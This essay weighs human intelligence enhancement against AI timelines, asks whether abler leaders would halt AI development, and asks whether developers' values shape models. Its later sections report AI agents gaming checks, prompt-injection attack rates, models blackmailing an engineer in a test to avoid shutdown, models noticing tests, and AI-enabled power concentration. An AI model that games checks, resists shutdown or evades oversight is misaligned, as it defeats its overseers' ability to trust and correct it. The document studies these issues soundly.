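Work on enhancement could still be worth funding despite the low odds that enhanced researchers will be ready in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good the work would do if that timeline came true. Benson-Tilsen points out that hardly anyone works on enhancement. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th to work on regulating AI, or the third to work on speeding up enhancement.

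Enhanced researchers would also arrive first only in unusual circumstances. Without a ban, another 25 years or more of heavily funded research, much of it by AI systems, would have to fail to produce transformative AI. The missing ideas would then be very hard to find, as Hsu expected, and exceptional people would be especially valuable.

### Creating the time

A halt to AI development would make the forecasts matter much less, but governments would have to keep it in force until at least the 2060s, through perhaps ten American presidential elections. Even with heavy funding from 2026, the first strongly enhanced researchers would start work between 2052 and 2062, and Yudkowsky and Soares would then give them years or decades to work.

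Slowing down would not be enough. If AGI is ten years away at the present pace, halving that pace would postpone it from 2036 to 2046, when the first strongly enhanced children would be at most 14. Even a slowdown is contentious. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express.

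Blue-sky research is hard to police, so a halt would probably get harder to enforce as theory advanced. This is why Benson-Tilsen wants work on enhancement to start now. If a halt can last only a limited time, bringing enhancement forward by a year helps as much as extending the halt by a year, and a halt in which nobody develops a way out is largely wasted.

A long halt could also lead to deaths that a superintelligence would have prevented. Bostrom objects that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, most of them within a few decades. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.8 billion would die during a 30-year halt. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligence could have prevented, and the objection is much weaker for anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everybody.

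### Skipping childhood

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but someone would first have to find a method that works well. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could take decades too, because researchers have no data on adult methods comparable to the natural data on genes. A researcher who tries a new treatment on one adult may wait a year for a single data point. Practice also raises scores on repeated tests, which makes a real gain hard to recognise. Adult brains have lost much of the flexibility of children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier keep most treatments out.

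Implants show how the delays add up. Benson-Tilsen estimates in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, and notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Neuralink has about a thousand connections, so engineers would need three tenfold increases to reach a million. If each took five years, the device would be ready in about 2041. A commenter on the overview adds that an adult who suddenly became cleverer might need around ten more years to master a new field. That gives 2051, about when the embryo route might produce results.

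That comparison slightly understates the case for implants, because a working AI researcher would already know the field and might benefit within months. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult methods if someone funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with several lines of experiment in parallel. Nobody has provided that funding, and even with it, a method that took ten years would come too late on Patel's forecast and only just in time on Ord's.

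### Researchers who already use AI

If AI tools counted as enhancement, there would be no wait, because today's AI developers already have them. Amodei told Patel that models were writing 90 per cent of the lines of code at Anthropic, and models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

There is some precedent for counting tools as enhancements. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote a report on "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant giving people computers and better ways of using them. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful man who relies on it. On a view like theirs, a researcher with a good AI model has a larger mind than one without.

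Benson-Tilsen disagrees. His *Overview* lists language models among possible methods of strong amplification but dismisses them with the word "no". He argues that thinking aids in general can take over peripheral tasks but can't improve the core of human thinking, because nobody can observe or properly describe that core.

Whether using an AI model counts as enhancement depends largely on who does the thinking. A researcher who uses a model to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics still understands more after the computer is switched off. This is enhancement in the ordinary sense, as learning from a good teacher would be. A researcher who asks a model to propose ten experiments and runs the most promising one may get more done, but the ability belongs mostly to the model. This is closer to delegation, and it probably accounts for a growing share of what laboratories do with AI.

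The available figures measure output rather than ability. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

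AI tools also don't create a separate group of more capable people, because everyone at a laboratory can use the same model and rivals usually have something similar within months. The tools don't supply people who can tell whether a solution to alignment is right, since a researcher who relied on a model to judge this would first have to know that the model was trustworthy.

### Who the builders would be

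It is still fairly clear who the builders are. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems did the research that led to transformative AI, the human builders would mainly be the people who decided how much computing power to give them, what to train the next model for, and whether to stop. That would shrink the group from thousands of researchers to a much smaller number of leaders.

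It would also become harder to say when the people responsible for transformative AI did their work. If a system trained in 2028 designs the transformative system of 2031, the people who trained the earlier system may have had the most influence on the result. They are already adults, and none of them was selected as an embryo using a polygenic score.

Automation might not be that quick. A reader of the *FAQ* expects AI systems to start building their own successors in the early 2030s, but slowly, because each round of learning means training a new model. It could take many years to find out how to speed this up, and humans might do so before the AI systems did. Benson-Tilsen found this "plausible-ish". The delay would give children selected in the 2020s some chance of joining the work before it was finished, though AI systems would have been doing most of it since those children were at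 school.

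## Whether abler researchers are safer researchers

If AI systems take over most of the research, one of the main decisions left to people will be whether to stop. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that smarter leaders of AI research would be more likely to stop, because they would better understand what they were building. He thinks today's leaders carry on mainly because they haven't grasped the danger, since most of them don't want everyone to die.

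He compares this to the start of a pandemic, when someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight can look at the first thousand cases and know at once how worried to be, and how soon. Similarly, he expects a clever enough AI researcher to see how many different goals a machine could have and how fast it could improve itself, and to conclude that nobody could control it.

### The size of the danger

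One background assumption of Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. If he is right, a leader who understands the situation has no reason to continue developing AGI without a solution. If the danger is real but smaller, a leader might understand it fully and still accept it to obtain medical cures or beat a rival.

Suppose each leader would stop if they judged the risk of catastrophe to be above 40 per cent, and the true risk is 50 per cent. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true risk, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for ordinary leaders and 5 for much abler ones. About 69 per cent of the ordinary leaders would stop, compared with 98 per cent of the abler ones. But if the true risk is 30 per cent, 31 per cent of the ordinary leaders would stop and only 2 per cent of the abler ones. Better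 judgement therefore makes leaders more likely to stop only if the true risk is above the level they would accept.

When greater ability does help, it helps most if several laboratories all have to stop. If the true risk is 50 per cent and ten leaders judge it independently, the chance that all ten stop is about 2.5 per cent with ordinary leaders and 79 per cent with abler ones. With nine abler leaders and one ordinary one, it is 56 per cent.

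These sums leave out self-deception. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but he thinks this is a matter of degree. People can easily stop worrying about something abstract that might happen in 20 years, but hardly anyone jumps off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Understanding can also make an abstract danger feel concrete. Viruses are invisible, but anyone who knows how HIV spreads would recoil from a needle that had just been in an infected person's arm.

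If he is wrong about this, greater ability could make things worse. Suppose the true risk is 50 per cent, but self-interest lowers every leader's estimate by 20 percentage points, so that the estimates centre on 30 per cent. Only 2 per cent of the abler leaders would then stop, compared with 31 per cent of the ordinary ones. More of the ordinary leaders would stop because random errors would happen to raise some of their estimates. Abler leaders are safer in this example only if ability reduces their bias as well as their random errors.

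### Cooperation in repeated games

A leader who sees the danger may still go on because rivals will. Economists study such problems with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version in which two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect and earn 25 each.

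Students at the University of Warwick took a test of visual reasoning and came back on another day to play a game for money. The researchers had sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them. For 45 minutes they played against a series of anonymous partners from their own group, and after each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the match would continue.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring group. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to a specific mistake. Lower scorers more often defected just after a round when both players had cooperated, which gained them two points immediately but could lose them many more later. In another game, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the two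 groups behaved similarly.

The higher scorers were apparently better at sticking to a profitable plan. They do not seem to have been kinder, since the groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it felt right.

Repetition makes that plan profitable. A match with a 75 per cent chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each. Someone who always defects, against a partner who stops cooperating after the first betrayal, can expect only 50 + 75 = 125. Trying to cooperate with a partner who always defects costs 13 points, the difference between 25 and 12 in the first round. It is therefore worth trying if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above

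13 / (13 + 67) ≈ 16 per cent

where 67 is the difference between 192 and 125. If the chance of continuing is only 50 per cent, the 67 shrinks to 21, and the required chance rises to 38 per cent. Proto and colleagues ran that version too. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was low in both groups, and the higher scorers had little advantage.

AI laboratories deal with one another repeatedly over matters such as safety standards, and abler leaders might be better at keeping agreements. But a race to superintelligence could have a final round, because the winner might no longer need to fear retaliation, and that makes it closer to the shorter game. The students also saw their partner's choice after every round, whereas a laboratory might not learn of a rival's secret training run until it was too late.

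Enhanced leaders would also have to deal with unenhanced ones, at least at first. The same team tested groups of mixed intelligence in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), with 214 participants in Heidelberg. Mixing raised cooperation overall, because lower scorers learned from higher scorers. But the higher scorers earned less than they did among themselves, and were less willing to resume cooperation after a partner defected. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. If a laboratory's head were known to be enhanced, negotiations with other laboratories might suffer in the same way.

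### Bias among able people

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found it for many well-known biases, and it was, if anything, slightly larger in people of higher cognitive ability. Ability was mostly unrelated to how well people avoided the biases in the study, so the abler participants had little reason to think themselves less biased.

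Journalists have sometimes exaggerated this result. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects a magazine piece that took the result to mean that clever people are more prone to bias in general. West and colleagues note that most biases studied elsewhere weaken as ability rises. The blind spot is an exception, but an awkward one for Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope that much smarter people would notice when they were rationalising.

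The people who run AI laboratories are mostly senior, but seniority may not make researchers safer either. *Biases in ecological research* reports that ecologists thought their own studies were less at risk of bias than other people's, and that this gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones.

The best-known experiment on ability and bias comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed them the results of an invented study. In one version, the study had tested a skin cream:

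| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream apparently did harm, since 75 per cent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. Many people notice that 223 users improved and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

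Most people got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 per cent answered correctly about the cream but only 57 per cent about guns. On guns, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. Kahan and colleagues concluded that able people use their ability selectively, to defend what their own side believes.

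That conclusion has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). People were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them. Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures and three mixed results among other teams' earlier attempts to replicate the result.

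The newer study is more favourable to Benson-Tilsen than the older one, but it doesn't fully support him. The more numerate participants were more accurate even when the truth was unwelcome, but they were just as biased towards their own side as everyone else. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) similarly concluded from a range of other experiments that this bias had very little to do with intelligence. So ability seems to reduce random error, but there is little sign that it reduces the kind of bias that made the abler leaders in the earlier example less likely to stop.

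Benson-Tilsen could reply that these experiments have low stakes. Kahan and colleagues make the same point about everyday politics, where a voter is hardly harmed by being wrong about gun laws but may lose friends by disagreeing with them. Similarly, a junior researcher's opinion barely changes the risk from an AI company's work but may affect their career. The head of a laboratory has more influence over the outcome, and so a better reason to get the answer right, but much more money and status to lose by deciding the work should stop.

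### Disagreement among AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. At least one of these people must be badly wrong, and lack of ability is probably not the reason.

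This suggests that once people are able enough to lead the field, something other than ability determines how worried they are. Ability may still matter across a wider range of people, just as height matters in basketball even though it is a poor guide to who plays best on a professional team, where all the players are tall.

Knowledge of the arguments may be part of it. The 2025 paper surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried tended to know least about the arguments for worrying. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21 per cent of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Benson-Tilsen might take the link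 between knowledge and worry as a sign that understanding the arguments makes people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about the subject.

Larger surveys give different impressions depending on the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and half of those who answered said 5 per cent or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed an existential threat. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not their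 main concern. These results are compatible because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

People who specialise in the risk give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of an upcoming summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. But people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to attend such a summit, as a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out. Another comment cites a forecasting tournament that brought together subject experts and proven forecasters. The middle 90 per cent of their estimates for extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. The participants had exchanged arguments for months, but this did little to narrow their disagreement.

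Even leaders who accept that the danger is serious have not stopped building AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly. These leaders may have convinced themselves that the danger is smaller than it is, but they must be aware of it. They mostly say that AI will be built anyway, and that careful people should be among those building it. A smarter leader might recognize flaws in this argument, or might make a stronger case for it.

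Benson-Tilsen's second argument doesn't require enhanced people to run the laboratories. A capabilities researcher can dismiss outside critics as people who don't really understand AI. That would be harder if a large number of obviously smarter and better-informed people almost all said that AGI must not be built. Hinton and Bengio are a partial test, since few people can claim to understand neural networks better than they do. Their warnings have changed some minds, but the warnings are easier to ignore because other experts disagree. Near-unanimity would probably be more persuasive, but greater expertise has not produced it so far.

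### Intelligence without strategic judgement

The reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* who pointed out that hardly any highly intelligent people work on AI risk concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Ten years ago, the reader reasoned, highly intelligent people might not have thought about AI, but now the subject is famous. If so, enhancement would create harder problems without making humanity any better at choosing among them.

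Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence is probably one of several rare abilities, along with solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding other people's minds. He thinks each needs high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. A higher IQ lets people with those traits achieve much more, while people without them can partly compensate with intelligence if they have the right ideas and put in a great deal of effort.

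His reply is consistent with what the reader observed. Suppose strategic competence requires both one-in-a-thousand intelligence and a separate one-in-a-thousand trait. Then 999 of every 1,000 highly intelligent people will lack the other trait, but ten times as many highly intelligent people will still include ten times as many who have both.

A fairer test of the reader's claim would compare the share of people at each level of ability who work on the problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3,000 people work on AI risk, and 1,000 of them are among 8 million people with IQs above 145. Then one in 8,000 of the very able would work on it, compared with about one in 4 million of everyone else. Employers' preference for able candidates would account for some of the gap, but ability could still matter a great deal even if nearly all able people did something else.

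Another reader also feared that enhancement would make people more capable but no wiser, and wanted a wisdom test to go with the IQ test. Geneticists can't select for a trait until they have measured it in hundreds of thousands of people, and there is no accepted test of wisdom. The reader thought wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence but harder to increase with drugs or genes. Moral enhancement would not make up for a lack of wisdom, because a kind person can still misjudge what is dangerous.

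Benson-Tilsen wants to work out how to measure wisdom, but he also argues that judgement is a difficult mental task, so more intelligence should improve it. This is plausible, but technical skill may improve first. A person who becomes much better at designing networks, and only a little better at noticing flaws in their own plans, is on the rising side of Wei Dai's inverted U. Safety work also depends on a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail even when it seems to work. Benson-Tilsen thinks this habit is less closely tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is.

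### People outside the experiments

The abler players in Heidelberg had IQs between 102 and 127. An IQ of 175, if a test could measure it, would be 48 points above the top of that range, the same gap as between 127 and 79. Kahan and colleagues' most numerate group was the top tenth of a national sample, equivalent to an IQ of about 119 or higher. These experiments are a fair guide to what to expect from the few points that embryo selection now offers, but a very poor guide to the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Such people might be able to correct their own biases, or they might defend them with arguments that nobody else could answer.

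The experiments also compare people of differing intelligence, and don't test what happens when someone becomes more intelligent. Students who score well on reasoning tests often had better schools, and perhaps more practice at being patient, which could explain some of their cooperation. A laboratory head whose ability rose at the age of 45 would keep the same friends, financial interests and public commitments. A child selected as an embryo would start with none of these and acquire them from parents and teachers of ordinary ability.

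Comparing siblings would remove some of these differences, since they usually grow up in the same home. If the abler sibling also cooperated more in the repeated game, upbringing would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could do this experiment without waiting for enhanced children to grow up, but very few of the siblings would have IQs much above 145.

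## Whether developers' values shape the systems they build

If high ability does not reliably make people careful, the heads of AI laboratories may differ mainly in what they want. Those differences affect the outcome only if they shape the systems the laboratories build or how people use them. Researchers can partly check this by asking existing language models from different developers the same questions and comparing the answers.

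### From builder to model

To make a language model, a company first trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It then trains the network further on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of the network's own answers. Somebody has to decide which texts to leave out, who does the rating and what counts as a good answer. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) points out that such decisions can build in an ideology whether or not anyone intends it.

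Some companies also write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is about 20,000 words long. According to *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, both when it shows the model example answers and when it rewards good ones. In the constitution, Anthropic describes powerful models as a new kind of force in the world and says their creators have a chance to influence what they embody.

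In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested how much a specification matters by training models on synthetic texts about different specifications, then giving them the same further training. The models could still end up with different values. This is better evidence than any comparison between companies, whose models differ in many ways at once.

Builders also decide how long to work on safety and when to release a model. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 extra staff to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In September OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

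Who controls access to a model matters even if the model has no values of its own. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to cybersecurity firms so they could repair the software. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #163* that Anthropic could have used the model to break into almost anyone's systems. A less scrupulous company might have done so.

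### Political leanings

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East to describe 3,991 politically prominent people. The request did not reveal the researchers' interest in politics. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how favourable it was on a five-point scale. The researchers repeated this in up to six languages. They also labelled the people with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union, and compared the models' average ratings for each tag.

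Western models gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. When the researchers compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese, the people the American models described most favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. For the Chinese models, they were mostly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more favourable descriptions of people with progressive views, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did so for people who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

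The final version of the study appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Co-author Tijl De Bie said the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could add up when so many people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

The paper's title claims slightly more than the study shows, because Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' ideology. The study placed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models close to xAI's, though few people would guess that those companies' leaders share Musk's politics. Buyl and colleagues also did not try to identify what caused the differences between models, since most companies disclose too little about how they train them.

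Language seems to matter at least as much as the maker. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had two American and two Chinese models write about 60 political issues, with 36,000 requests to each. On the whole, American models wrote more favourably about the United States and Chinese models about China, most clearly on sensitive subjects such as Tibet and the Uyghurs. But the averages for two of the models are surprisingly close:

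| Answers on China-related issues that were mostly or wholly negative | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 33% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 34% | 15% |

Each company's model was the same in both columns, so much of the shift probably comes from the text that exists in each language, which the developers did not write.

Models from different makers also share some political leanings. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave a political questionnaire to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each statement, and found that larger models leaned further towards the libertarian left. The models included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, whose makers, Meta and Alibaba, have little politically in common. However, the researchers could push the answers towards other positions by adjusting the models' internal activity, so a developer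 who wanted a particular slant could probably get one.

### Owners and governments

A government can evidently shape how a model behaves, whatever its developers' own values. Chinese companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared how Chinese and foreign models handled 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and the Western models at most 3 per cent. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek's model at first answered candidly about the Tiananmen Square protests and later began to refuse.

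An owner's opinions can also affect a system's answers. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, who grew up there, had made similar claims. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and reversed it. Two months later the programmer Simon Willison asked a new version which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and saw it search for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He found no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had inferred who made it and searched for the company's or Musk's view. The company then changed the instructions to discourage this.

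A company's attempt to build its values into a system can have results it didn't intend. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to depict a range of people, and in 2024 users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got some who were black or Asian. Google apologised and suspended the feature.

Sometimes a model behaves in ways that nobody at the company wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent identical political requests from Australia to ten commercial models. American models sometimes applied the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries to users elsewhere. An AI-generated entry in a public incident database, OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), adds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise China's leader, Xi Jinping, but readily criticised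 the leaders of democracies. It is hard to believe that four American companies all set out to protect Xi. The entry attributes the behaviour to a mixture of training data and safety mechanisms.

### Cheating

Political opinions are a minor matter compared with whether a system does what people ask. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives most of these rates, and the one for Gemini 4 Neon is from the tracker itself:

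| Model | Developer | Cheating rate across 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models differ by nearly 55 percentage points, while Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's best model differ by about 7. Google's values can hardly have changed that much between models. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. The rate would then depend on how well the developer designs its checks. That takes skill and money, though a company that cares more about honesty may devote more of both to it.

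The ranking also changes with the test. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page or document. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time against these models, compared with 64.7 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So it would be difficult to use these results to rank the developers by how much they care about safety.

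Anthropic's own figures show a similar but smaller spread. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company's automated misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, warned that larger models are also better at recognising when someone is testing them.

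### How well training instils values

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own model, Claude, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to do this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its training. Almost all the safety examples were ordinary conversations, but in the test the model was acting on its own with software tools.

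They tried several remedies on older Claude models. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked about as well as the best direct training, using one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

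These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to give a model good values, since neither the advice nor the stories resembled the test. But training on problems like those in the test raised the test score without improving the results of separate audits. A well-meaning developer who used that method could easily mistake the higher score for success.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because some methods can generalize well even if most do not. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing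 it out, which makes problems harder to catch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no developer can test a model in every situation it might meet.

### Skill and intention

If developers cannot reliably give a system the values they choose, their skill may matter more than their values. Let v be the chance that the builders' aims are good for humanity, and s the chance that the system ends up with the aims they intended. If the two are independent, there are three possible results:

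- The system has good aims, with probability v × s.
- It faithfully serves bad aims, with probability (1 − v) × s.
- It has aims that nobody chose, with probability 1 − s.

With invented numbers, the results look like this:

| | v | s | Good aims | Bad aims, faithfully served | Aims nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 20% | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| Better values | 90% | 20% | 18% | 2% | 80% |
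| More skill | 70% | 80% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 72% | 8% | 20% |

From the starting point, improving builders' skill does far more good than improving their values, but it also quadruples the chance that a powerful system will faithfully serve bad aims. Once builders have that skill, better values cut the chance from 24 to 8 per cent. On their own assumptions, people who think alignment is nearly hopeless can therefore be right to worry more about builders' skill, while people who think it is nearly solved can be right to worry more about builders' values.

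In reality v and s are not independent, because builders who care about safety can spend more on it or wait until they understand their systems better. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on this when he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, but doubts that careful work by today's companies is enough to make the risks small.

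### Choices that could last

xAI could correct Grok's instructions soon after users complained. Early choices about transformative AI would matter much more if nobody could correct them later. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that whoever controls superintelligence might take over, even if the system itself is perfectly obedient. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems fought, governed and produced the country's wealth would need far fewer people's consent.

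Rapid progress would make this harder to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts and parliaments keep working at their usual pace. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

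Concentrated power need not last, since rulers die and their successors often want something else. Value lock-in requires a way to stop that drift. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could provide one. A regime could store a detailed description of its values, copy it without errors, and use AI systems that don't age to enforce it. If a regime has a constant yearly chance p of losing its founding values, it has an even chance of keeping them for about

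0.69 / p years

A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, that would rise to about 6,900 years. Nobody knows whether AI could make a regime that stable, and a rival power or a flaw in the original description could still bring it down.

A much weaker kind of persistence already exists, because developers use one model to help train the next. In Kutasov and colleagues' best method, Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. A model's judgement, including any blind spots, can therefore influence its successors. Developers can still change the constitution and train again, so this is far from lock-in.

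### Law, customers and staff

Critics can reply that developers are not free to build whatever they like. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House used emergency powers in 2026 to hold up the most advanced models, and briefly delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Customers also influence what developers build. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model takes a more pro-Chinese line than Alibaba's because Baidu sells mainly to the domestic market. Competition for staff can influence developers too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

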